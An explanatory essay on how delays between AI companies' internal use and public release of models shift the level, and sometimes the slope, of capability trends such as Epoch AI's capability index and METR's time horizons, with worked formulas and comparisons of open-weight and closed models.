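# Do unreleased AI models distort the slope of capability trends or only their level?

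## How AI capability trends are drawn and what they leave out

An AI capability trend is a line drawn through the test scores of successive AI models. Its slope measures how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI will reach a given ability. Two such trends are widely used. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the independent research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete.

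Both organizations plot each model by its release date. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a public chart shows each capability later than it was first achieved. How much that matters depends on whether the reader wants to know how capable AI is today or how fast it is improving.

### From test scores to a line

An analyst draws a capability trend by scoring each model on a common scale, plotting the scores by release date, dropping every model that did not beat all earlier releases, and fitting a line through the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this filter "SOTA on release" (SOTA stands for state of the art) and describes it as the default in earlier work by Epoch AI and METR.

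Epoch AI publishes the list of record-setters behind its own trend. For reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the list begins in September 2024:

| Model | Company | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
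| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

A model released in February 2025 with a score of 141 would not appear on this list, even if its buyers found it useful. The line Epoch AI fits through the record-setting reasoning models rises 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

The usual fitting method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. It allows for error in the scores but treats the dates as exact.

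The filter also makes the trend sensitive to how often companies release models. A company that splits one large improvement into three releases adds three points to the chart, and Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can make progress look faster even when the underlying rate of improvement hasn't changed. Its analysts therefore repeated their work with other versions of the data, including a daily series that connects successive records with straight lines. Their main finding held in every version. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted new scores best. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysts could not settle on a precise growth rate.

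### The capability index

Benchmarks wear out. Within months or a few years of a benchmark's launch the best models score close to 100%, and older and newer models often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses to get around this. It resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

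score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α_b is higher when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. On a benchmark with a high α_b, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small gain in capability. With α_b at 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%.

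A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still end up on one scale, because other models were tested on both benchmarks, and their scores make it possible to estimate how difficult one benchmark is relative to the other.

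The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Two points therefore have to be fixed, and the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2 is thus 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

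One number cannot capture everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Scores also changed slightly when Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in the fall of 2026, by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty.

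The formula doesn't use dates, so Ho and colleagues assumed nothing about time when they found that frontier capability had risen in a roughly straight line. A wrong date moves a model's point left or right on the graph but doesn't change its score.

### The time horizon

METR measures capability in a more tangible unit, human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, measured in human hours. The model itself usually works several times faster.

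Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so METR's trend is exponential. Suppose the best horizon is 1 hour in January, 2 hours in July, 4 hours the next January and 8 hours the July after that. On an ordinary axis these points curve steeply upward. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, they form a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H(0) + t / T

Here H(t) is the horizon after t months and T is the doubling time, six months in this example. The slope is 1/T, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line.

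The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to estimated capability, with an R² of 0.85, so a trend that is straight on one chart should be nearly straight on the other.

Equal steps up the logarithmic axis are not necessarily equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that they are. Difficulty for AI barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a stretch of fast growth on the chart can come partly from how the axis is scaled.

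METR has warned since May 2026 that its task suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Both the update and METR's time-horizon chart cover public models. METR sometimes tests a model before launch, but its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public.

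### Level and slope

The trend level is the height of the fitted line at a given date, and the trend slope is how fast the line rises per month or year.

A line that starts at 150 index points on 1 January and climbs one point a month has a level of 150 on that day, a level of 156 on 1 July, and a slope of 12 points per year. A second line that starts at 144 on the same day and also climbs one point a month has the same slope but a lower level, so it reaches 150 half a year later. A third line that starts at 150 but climbs 18 points per year has the same initial level as the first but a steeper slope, and after a year it is 6 points above the first line.

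Dividing a vertical gap by the slope converts it into time. At Epoch AI's 14 points per year, the 5-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress.

Measurement errors can greatly change the level of a capability trend while barely changing its slope. METR's estimates for single models are rough. It put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors counted the long-run slope among the most important numbers to estimate and considered the exact horizon of any one model much less important. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how well the slope holds up to errors. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although people differ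 a lot in speed. A systematic error as large as those differences would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

On a logarithmic axis, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises every point by the same height, about 1.2 doublings, so the line moves up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the slope, though the public data can't settle whether it does. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. Recent models get their horizons from the long tasks, so their horizons would be too low relative to those of earlier models, and the line would rise too slowly.

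### Two frontiers

These errors affect the heights of the points. There are also errors in their dates, because a company's best model is seldom one it has released. The internal frontier is the highest capability of any model in use inside an AI company at a given date, released or not. The public frontier is the highest capability of any model released by that date.

A model's release delay is the time between its first internal use and its public release, so it is fixed once the model launches. The frontier lag on a given date is the time since the internal frontier first reached the level of that date's public frontier. It grows every day until a public release sets a new record. (*Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic evaluations, uses the term in a different sense.)

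Staff at a hypothetical company start using model A, with a score of 150, on 1 January, model B (154) on 1 March and model C (158) on 1 June. The company releases A on 1 April and B on 1 July, delays of three and four months.

| Date | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 154 (B) | 150 (A) | 3 months |
| 1 June | 158 (C) | 150 (A) | 5 months |
| 1 July | 158 (C) | 154 (B) | 4 months |

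On the day a record-setting model is released, the frontier lag equals that model's release delay, and it stays longer than that delay until the next record-setting release.

### What counts as internal use

Writers on AI governance disagree about which models to call internally deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". By this definition, a model stops being internally deployed once the public can use it, even if the company's researchers keep using it as before. A model available only to staff counts even if none of them use it.

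In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, or maintaining core infrastructure. They chose this definition to include models that do such work and are also sold to customers.

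In a capability trend, it is better to date a model from when the company's staff start using it than from when it first exists, whether or not the company alone has access. A finished model that only a few people are testing does not yet raise the internal frontier. It does so once staff rely on it for real work, because it can then affect what the company builds next. It is also hard to say when a model first exists, since a training run produces a long series of intermediate versions.

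The date of first use is also imprecise. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Staff may have first used a weaker version than the one the public eventually got. If so, assigning the released model's score to the date of first use places the capability somewhat too early.

### What the release date records

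Public charts plot each model at its release date, which the company can bring forward or put off without changing the model. In Epoch AI's list, o3 came 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points more. A line through those two points alone would climb about 55 points per year. That figure isn't believable, because the 16 days are the gap between two companies' launch dates and give little evidence of when either company first had the capability. Launch timing distorts a line fitted to a long series of releases much less than one fitted to the last few, which is what people look at when they suspect a recent change of pace.

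In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the speed-up of the ECI frontier in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then held the record for a while. The slope of Anthropic's own line roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. If that is right, different companies set the industry line at different times. Those companies may have different release habits, so the typical release delay for models on the line can change when the leader does.

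Models that are never released don't appear on the chart because they have no release date to plot. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

Analysts use release dates because they are public, while dates of first internal use are mostly private. Privileged access only partly solves this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anyone who reads a public trend therefore has to work out which dating errors shift the whole line and which change its slope, without knowing how large the errors are.

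## Why a constant delay shifts the trend without changing its slope

If companies released every model the same number of months after first using it, every point on a public chart would sit that many months too far to the right. The whole line would shift with the points, so it would show the wrong level on any given date but still have the correct slope.

### Steady progress

Let F(t) be the internal frontier at time t, and let L be a frontier lag that never changes. The public frontier P(t) is then the internal frontier of L months ago:

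P(t) = F(t − L)

Suppose that the internal frontier is a straight line that starts at c and rises b points per year, so that F(t) = c + bt. With L in years,

P(t) = c + b(t − L) = F(t) − bL

The internal and public lines both rise b points per year, and a lag of L years puts the public line bL points lower. At the 14 points per year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models, a three-month lag lowers the public line by 3.5 points. Epoch AI's fitted line reached 160 around 20 April 2026. If companies had used each model for three months before launch, the internal line reached 160 around 20 January and 163.5 by 20 April. A forecaster who extends the public line to a threshold gets a date three months after the internal line reaches it, whether the threshold is one year away or ten.

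Real frontiers rise in steps, and real scores scatter around the line, but the result survives both. Least squares calculates the slope from the dates tᵢ and scores yᵢ of the models, with t̄ and ȳ as their averages:

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Adding L to every date also adds L to the average date, so the differences tᵢ − t̄ don't change, and neither does the slope. Equal delays keep the models in the same order, so the same ones count as record-setters. With a stepped frontier, L is the release delay that all the models share rather than the frontier lag, which grows between record-setting launches.

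On METR's time-horizon chart, a constant lag produces a constant ratio. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in L months, so

internal horizon / public horizon = 2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of four months and a lag of three, the ratio is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. When the best public model has a horizon of 10 hours, the best internal model has one of about 17. The same lag hides more when progress is faster:

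| Frontier lag | Ratio if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The difference in hours between the internal and public horizons keeps growing even though their ratio is fixed. If the horizon doubles every four months and public models lag by three months, the internal lead is 7 hours when the public horizon is 10 hours, and 14 hours when it is 20.

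### Progress that speeds up

The equation P(t) = F(t − L) doesn't require a straight line. Whatever shape the internal frontier has, the public frontier has the same shape L months later. But on any given date the two frontiers are at different points along that shape, and their slopes can differ:

P′(t) = F′(t − L)

The prime stands for the slope, so today's public slope equals the internal slope of L months ago. If the trend is a straight line, that is also today's internal slope, but if the trend curves, the internal slope has changed since then.

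Take an internal frontier that bends steadily upward:

F(t) = bt + ½at²

Its slope is b + at, so the slope itself rises by a each year. The public slope is b + a(t − L), which is too low by aL. Suppose b is 12 points per year, a is 6 and the lag is three months, with the same curve already under way before year 0:

| Year | Internal slope (points per year) | Public slope (points per year) | Public frontier is lower by |
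|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10.5 | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 18 | 16.5 | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 24 | 22.5 | 5.8 points |

The public slope is always 1.5 points per year too low, so the internal lead grows by 1.5 points every year. The public trend still has the correct acceleration, since both slopes rise by 6 points per year each year. If progress were slowing, a would be negative and the public slope would be too high. On a time-horizon chart with a shrinking doubling time, the public doubling time equals the internal doubling time from L months earlier.

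Fitting a straight line, which is the usual practice, can make the estimated slope more out of date than the release delay does. When progress accelerates steadily and the points are spread evenly over time, the least-squares line has the slope that the curve had in the middle of the period. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models covers the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. If progress had accelerated steadily during that time, the fitted slope would have been about ten months out of date with no release delay, and about thirteen months out of date with a three-month delay.

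### A sudden bend

Progress can also change pace abruptly. If the internal slope jumps on a certain day, the public slope makes the same jump L months later. During those L months, the public chart still has the old slope and the internal lead widens. After that, the public slope matches the internal slope again, and the ratio of the new slope to the old one is correct too.

Epoch AI found a bend of this kind in data from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 models that had set a record, tried 5,000 dates for a bend, and kept the date at which two connected straight lines fitted best. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points per year after that, a slope ratio of 1.85. With a constant lag of three months, the internal frontier would have bent around 8 January 2024. The internal lead would have grown from 2.1 points to 3.9 over the next three months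 and then remained constant.

A three-month shift is small compared with the uncertainty about when the bend happened. The 90% interval for the bend's date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI didn't test the two lines against smooth exponential growth. If progress was speeding up gradually, the public slope was slightly too low throughout, not just for three months.

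The delay matters more to someone watching for the next speed-up. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months of it reaching the benchmark data. If the data cover only released models and the lag is three months, detection comes five to six months after the speed-up began inside the companies.

### Gaps in months and gaps in points

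There are two ways to measure the distance between a leading frontier and a trailing one. The horizontal gap is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands today. The vertical gap is the number of points by which the leader is ahead today. For a constant lag L, the vertical gap is

F(t) − F(t − L) = L × (average slope of F over the last L months)

A constant time lag produces a constant capability gap only if the leader's frontier is a straight line. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, the capability gap doubles even though the lag hasn't changed. If the gap instead stays at 4 points while progress doubles in speed, the follower has halved its lag.

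Outsiders can't check any of this on the internal and public frontiers because they see only the public one. They can see both frontiers when they compare closed models with open-weight ones. Customers use a closed model over the internet, while the company runs it on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run it themselves. The best closed models are usually ahead. The comparison is imperfect because it involves different models, usually from different companies, whereas a release delay concerns one model before and after launch. But the arithmetic of the gaps is the same.

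In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounds to "around 3 months". The gap in scores averaged 7 points (interval 0 to 14). For each score, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so, then averaged the results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as level with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

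A second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months horizontally and 8 points vertically, with an interval from 7 to 11 points. The horizontal gap is half a month longer than in the first estimate, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind, because the first estimate averages over scores and the second over days, and four months is well within the first one's interval.

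The months and the points in the second estimate don't match each other either. At 14 points per year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided when an open-weight model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model needed to win in only 5% of them to count as having caught up. This rule shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which is 7 points at the same slope. The stricter figure is the better comparison for a release delay, because a model that a company uses first and releases later is equally capable on both dates.

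### Is the open-weight lag constant?

Measured in months, the lag has been fairly steady since late 2025. The dated scores that Epoch AI publishes make it possible to calculate both gaps for individual models under the strict rule. The models below each set a record among open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Date | Score | First closed model at that score | Horizontal gap | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
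| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month | 3 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months | 4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months | 8 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months | 10 points |
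| Kimi K3 | End of July 2026 (announced date for the weights) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5 months | 5 points |

From November 2025 on, the horizontal gap stays between five and seven months, while the vertical gap ranges from 4 points to 10. The vertical gap varies partly because the closed frontier rises in steps. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, the vertical gap jumped from 7.5 points to 10.7, while the horizontal gap grew by three days.

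A constant lag between closed and open models fits earlier data badly. DeepSeek-R1 came only 34 days after o1. By Epoch AI's estimate, there was no gap in summer 2024, because Llama 3.1-405B was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the gap as "a constant-ish lag" and suggests a reason. Companies that develop open-weight models have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and that ratio probably hasn't changed much. They partly make up for the shortfall by copying the leaders' methods and by training on the output of the leaders' models. Both take time, and even a company that understood a new closed model on the day of its launch would need perhaps three months to train its own. Such a delay lasts the same number of months however many points the leaders gain in the meantime. According to the essay, the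 gap will probably widen if the leaders' new data centers increase their advantage in computing power.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis argues that progress follows a repeating cycle rather than one continuous trend. A leading company discovers something new, such as reasoning models, and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how it was done and close the gap until the next discovery. The narrow gap in January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models, fits this account. The wider gap later that year also fits if the leaders had made another discovery by then. A lag that rises and falls like this can look constant in a long-run average.

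Others have found the lag shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's time horizons and concludes that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio follows from the closed models' doubling time of 5.5 months, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. But Mozilla also reports a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models, so the lag can't stay constant. At those rates it would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear in about eleven months.

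The target date of one such forecast has already passed. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

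The size of the lag also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag on its tests had shrunk. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

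Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are not public, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. If this effort adds the same number of points to every open-weight model, it raises the level of the open-weight trend without changing its slope. If the effort has grown over time, it also makes the slope too steep, and part of any apparent catching up comes from the effort to raise public scores rather than from better capabilities.

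Epoch AI also warns that closed companies don't always release their best models, so open-weight models are further behind the internal frontier than behind the public one. Constant lags add. If open-weight models trail the best released models by M months, and those trail the internal frontier by L months, the open-weight frontier is F(t − L − M). With a lag of six months behind released models and an assumed release delay of three months, the best downloadable model matches what the leading companies had internally nine months ago.

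## What happens when the delay grows or shrinks

A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is, and a shrinking one makes it look faster. If companies hold each new model longer than the last, each point on the chart sits further to the right of its true date than the one before, so the line flattens. If they hold each model for less time than the last, the points move closer together and the line steepens.

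### The formula

Let L(t) be the frontier lag on date t. The public frontier is still the internal frontier of L months ago:

P(t) = F(t − L(t))

The chain rule of calculus gives the slope:

P′(t) = F′(t − L) · (1 − L′)

F′(t − L) is the internal slope L months ago, and it alone determines the public slope when the lag is constant. L′ is the number of months the lag gains per calendar month. Each calendar month, the public frontier advances through 1 − L′ months of internal progress. If the lag grows by a quarter of a month every month, the public frontier covers three-quarters of a month of internal progress each month, and its slope is 25% too low. If the lag shrinks at the same rate, the slope is 25% too high. If companies stop releasing models, the lag grows by a full month every month, so 1 − L′ is zero and the public line is flat.

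It is usually easier to estimate the lag at two dates than its rate of change on one. Suppose the public frontier gains ΔP over T months while the lag changes by ΔL. The internal frontier made the same gain earlier, in T − ΔL months, so

average internal slope = ΔP / (T − ΔL)

Only the lags at the two ends of the window count. Whatever the lag did in between cancels out.

Companies are more likely to record a delay by the date when staff started using the model. Let d(s) be the release delay of the model that came into internal use on date s. The public gets that model on date s + d(s). Moving s forward by one month moves the release date forward by 1 + d′ months, and the formula becomes

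P′ = F′(s) / (1 + d′)

The two formulas give the same answer, but one measures time by dates of first internal use and the other by release dates. Suppose the delay grows by one month for every three months between dates of first internal use. Then d′ is 1/3 and the factor is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The corresponding release dates are four months apart, so L′ is 1/4 and 1 − L′ is also 0.75. Using 1/3 for L′ by mistake would give 0.67.

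The version with d′ fails if a company releases a newer model before an older one. If the newer model is also stronger, the older one never sets a public record, so it drops out of the trend.

### Two worked examples

In the first example, companies become more cautious. The true doubling time of the time horizon is four months, and the lag grows from two months to eight over two years. In the second, competition pushes companies to launch sooner. The true doubling time is seven months, and the lag shrinks from seven months to one over three years.

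| | Growing lag | Shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Length of window | 24 months | 36 months |
| Change in lag | +6 months | −6 months |
| Internal progress that becomes public | 18 months | 42 months |
| True doubling time | 4 months | 7 months |
| Doublings on the public chart | 18 / 4 = 4.5 | 42 / 7 = 6 |
| Apparent doubling time | 24 / 4.5 = 5.3 months | 36 / 6 = 6 months |
| Internal horizon / public horizon at the start | 1.4 | 2.0 |
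| Internal horizon / public horizon at the end | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The growing lag distorts a forecast more than a constant one. Suppose the public horizon at the end of the first example is 10 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach 640 hours, about four months of human work. That is six doublings away, or 32 months at the apparent rate. But the best internal model is already at 40 hours, only four doublings away, which take 16 months at the actual rate. Of the 16-month error, eight months come from the lag and eight from the wrong slope. For a more distant threshold, only the error from the slope would grow.

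### A test on open-weight models

The open-weight and closed frontiers are both public, so the lag between them can be used to try the window formula on real data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that this lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's dated scores show the same change. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K2 Thinking 290 days later, the open-weight record rose 6.4 points, so someone who saw only open-weight models would have measured about 8 points per year.

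The closed model o1 had reached DeepSeek-R1's score 34 days earlier, and o3 had reached Kimi K2 Thinking's score 204 days earlier. By this count the lag grew by 170 days, so the closed frontier made the same gain in 120 days, a rate of 19 points per year. That rate is too high, because o1 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 3 points but o3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking by only 1. If each open-weight model is instead matched with the last closed record below its score, the lag grew by only 90 days and the corrected slope is 12 points per year. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models, 14 points per year, lies between the two. The formula corrects the slope in the right direction, but over less than a year the estimates vary widely because the frontier advances in steps.

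*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes the same difficulty. Models arrive every few weeks or months and rarely have equal scores, so matching a model with the next one up or down overstates or understates the gap. Its author prefers to fit smooth lines to the Chinese and US models and compare the lines, which also shows how fast the gap is changing.

### Why growth has no limit and shrinkage does

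A company cannot release a model before it has one, so the lag cannot fall below zero. If the lag is L₀ at the start of a window, at most L₀ months of extra internal progress can become public during it. Over T months of steady progress, the public slope can therefore be too high by a factor of at most 1 + L₀/T. A growing lag has no such ceiling. The table compares a lag of six months that shrinks to zero during the window with a lag that grows by one month in every four:

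| Length of window | Shrinking lag: public slope too high by | Growing lag: public slope too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 10% | 25% |

A shrinking lag can severely distort the slope for a short time but has little effect over five years. If the lag instead kept growing and was 15 months longer after five years, the slope would still be 25% too low.

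The one-time gain from closing the gap between internal and public models could be small. In November 2026, Brinton argued in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that companies should be allowed to use only released models for their own research. Using a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic, Brinton calculated that the company's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones from late February to late September 2026 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index. If such a rule closed a 5-point gap during a year in which the internal frontier rose 25 points, the public frontier would rise 30. The next year, both would rise by the same amount.

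### Short windows

The bias ends once the lag stops changing, whatever its length. L′ is then zero, and new points on the public chart rise at the correct rate again. But a line fitted through the whole period keeps part of the error, and that part is larger for shorter windows. A three-month change in the lag alters the slope by 50% over six months, 25% over a year and 5% over five years.

A sudden change in the lag can tilt a least-squares line more than the window formula gives. If the lag drops by three months in the middle of a two-year window, the public line jumps by three months' worth of progress. With evenly spread points, the fitted slope is then 19% too high, while comparing only the two endpoints gives a slope 12.5% too high. A jump near either end of the window changes the fitted slope less.

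Changes in the delay matter for recent estimates of Anthropic's progress because those estimates cover only a few months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic measured its slope before and after several possible turning points. With the turning point at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points per year, a ratio of 4.28. The second slope covers only the two months until Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Anthropic held Mythos Preview before release for one month less than it held Opus 4.6, those two months contain three months of internal progress, and the true slope was nearer 45. If it held Mythos Preview for one month more, the true slope was nearer 135. With the turning point at Opus 4.5, a little over four months before Mythos Preview, the slope was 28.8 points per year and the ratio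 was 1.86. The same one-month difference would change that slope to about 23 or 37.

On a public chart, a sudden drop in the delay looks like a real leap in capability, because both make the line jump and then continue at its old slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors), says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out this reading because they continue the faster climb.

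If the lag grows at the same rate before and after a turning point, both public slopes are too low by the same factor, so the slope ratio is still correct. But if a lag that had been growing by one month every four months stops growing, the public slope rises by a third even though progress inside the companies has not sped up. A forecaster could mistake this rise for faster research.

### When another company takes the lead

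The industry's lag can change even if every company's delay is constant. The trend follows whichever company is ahead, so the lag is that company's delay, and it changes when a company with a different delay takes the lead. This may already have happened if, as nostalgebraist argues, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Suppose company A improves by 12 points per year and releases each model after one month. Company B improves by 24 points per year and releases after six months. In month 0, B's internal models catch up with A's at 150 points, and the industry's internal frontier starts rising twice as fast.

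| Month | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 (B) | 150 (A) | 1 month |
| 5 | 160 (B) | 154 (A) | 3 months |
| 11 | 172 (B) | 160 (A and B) | 6 months |
| 15 | 180 (B) | 168 (B) | 6 months |

The public line does not speed up until month 11, although neither company waits longer than six months to release a model. B's released models take that long to catch up with A's, which are five months newer and still improving. Between months 1 and 11 the lag grows by half a month every month, which exactly cancels the doubling in pace.

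If the delays are reversed, so that A waits six months to release and B waits one, the public line bends upward too early. B's released models overtake A's four months before B takes the lead internally. The public slope then doubles while the internal frontier is still rising at its old rate, and the lag shrinks from six months to one. Anyone who dates a speed-up from a public chart therefore needs to know whether the leader changed around the same time and which company releases sooner.

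### Stronger models that take longer to release

Delays may also lengthen because models become harder to release safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had much stronger models than they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Some employees have discussed keeping future frontier models internal permanently. If that happened, the lag would grow by a month every month.

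Caution can slow progress without lengthening the lag between internal and public models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Delaying pretraining holds back the internal frontier as well as the public one, so the slowdown on the public chart reflects a real slowdown in capabilities.

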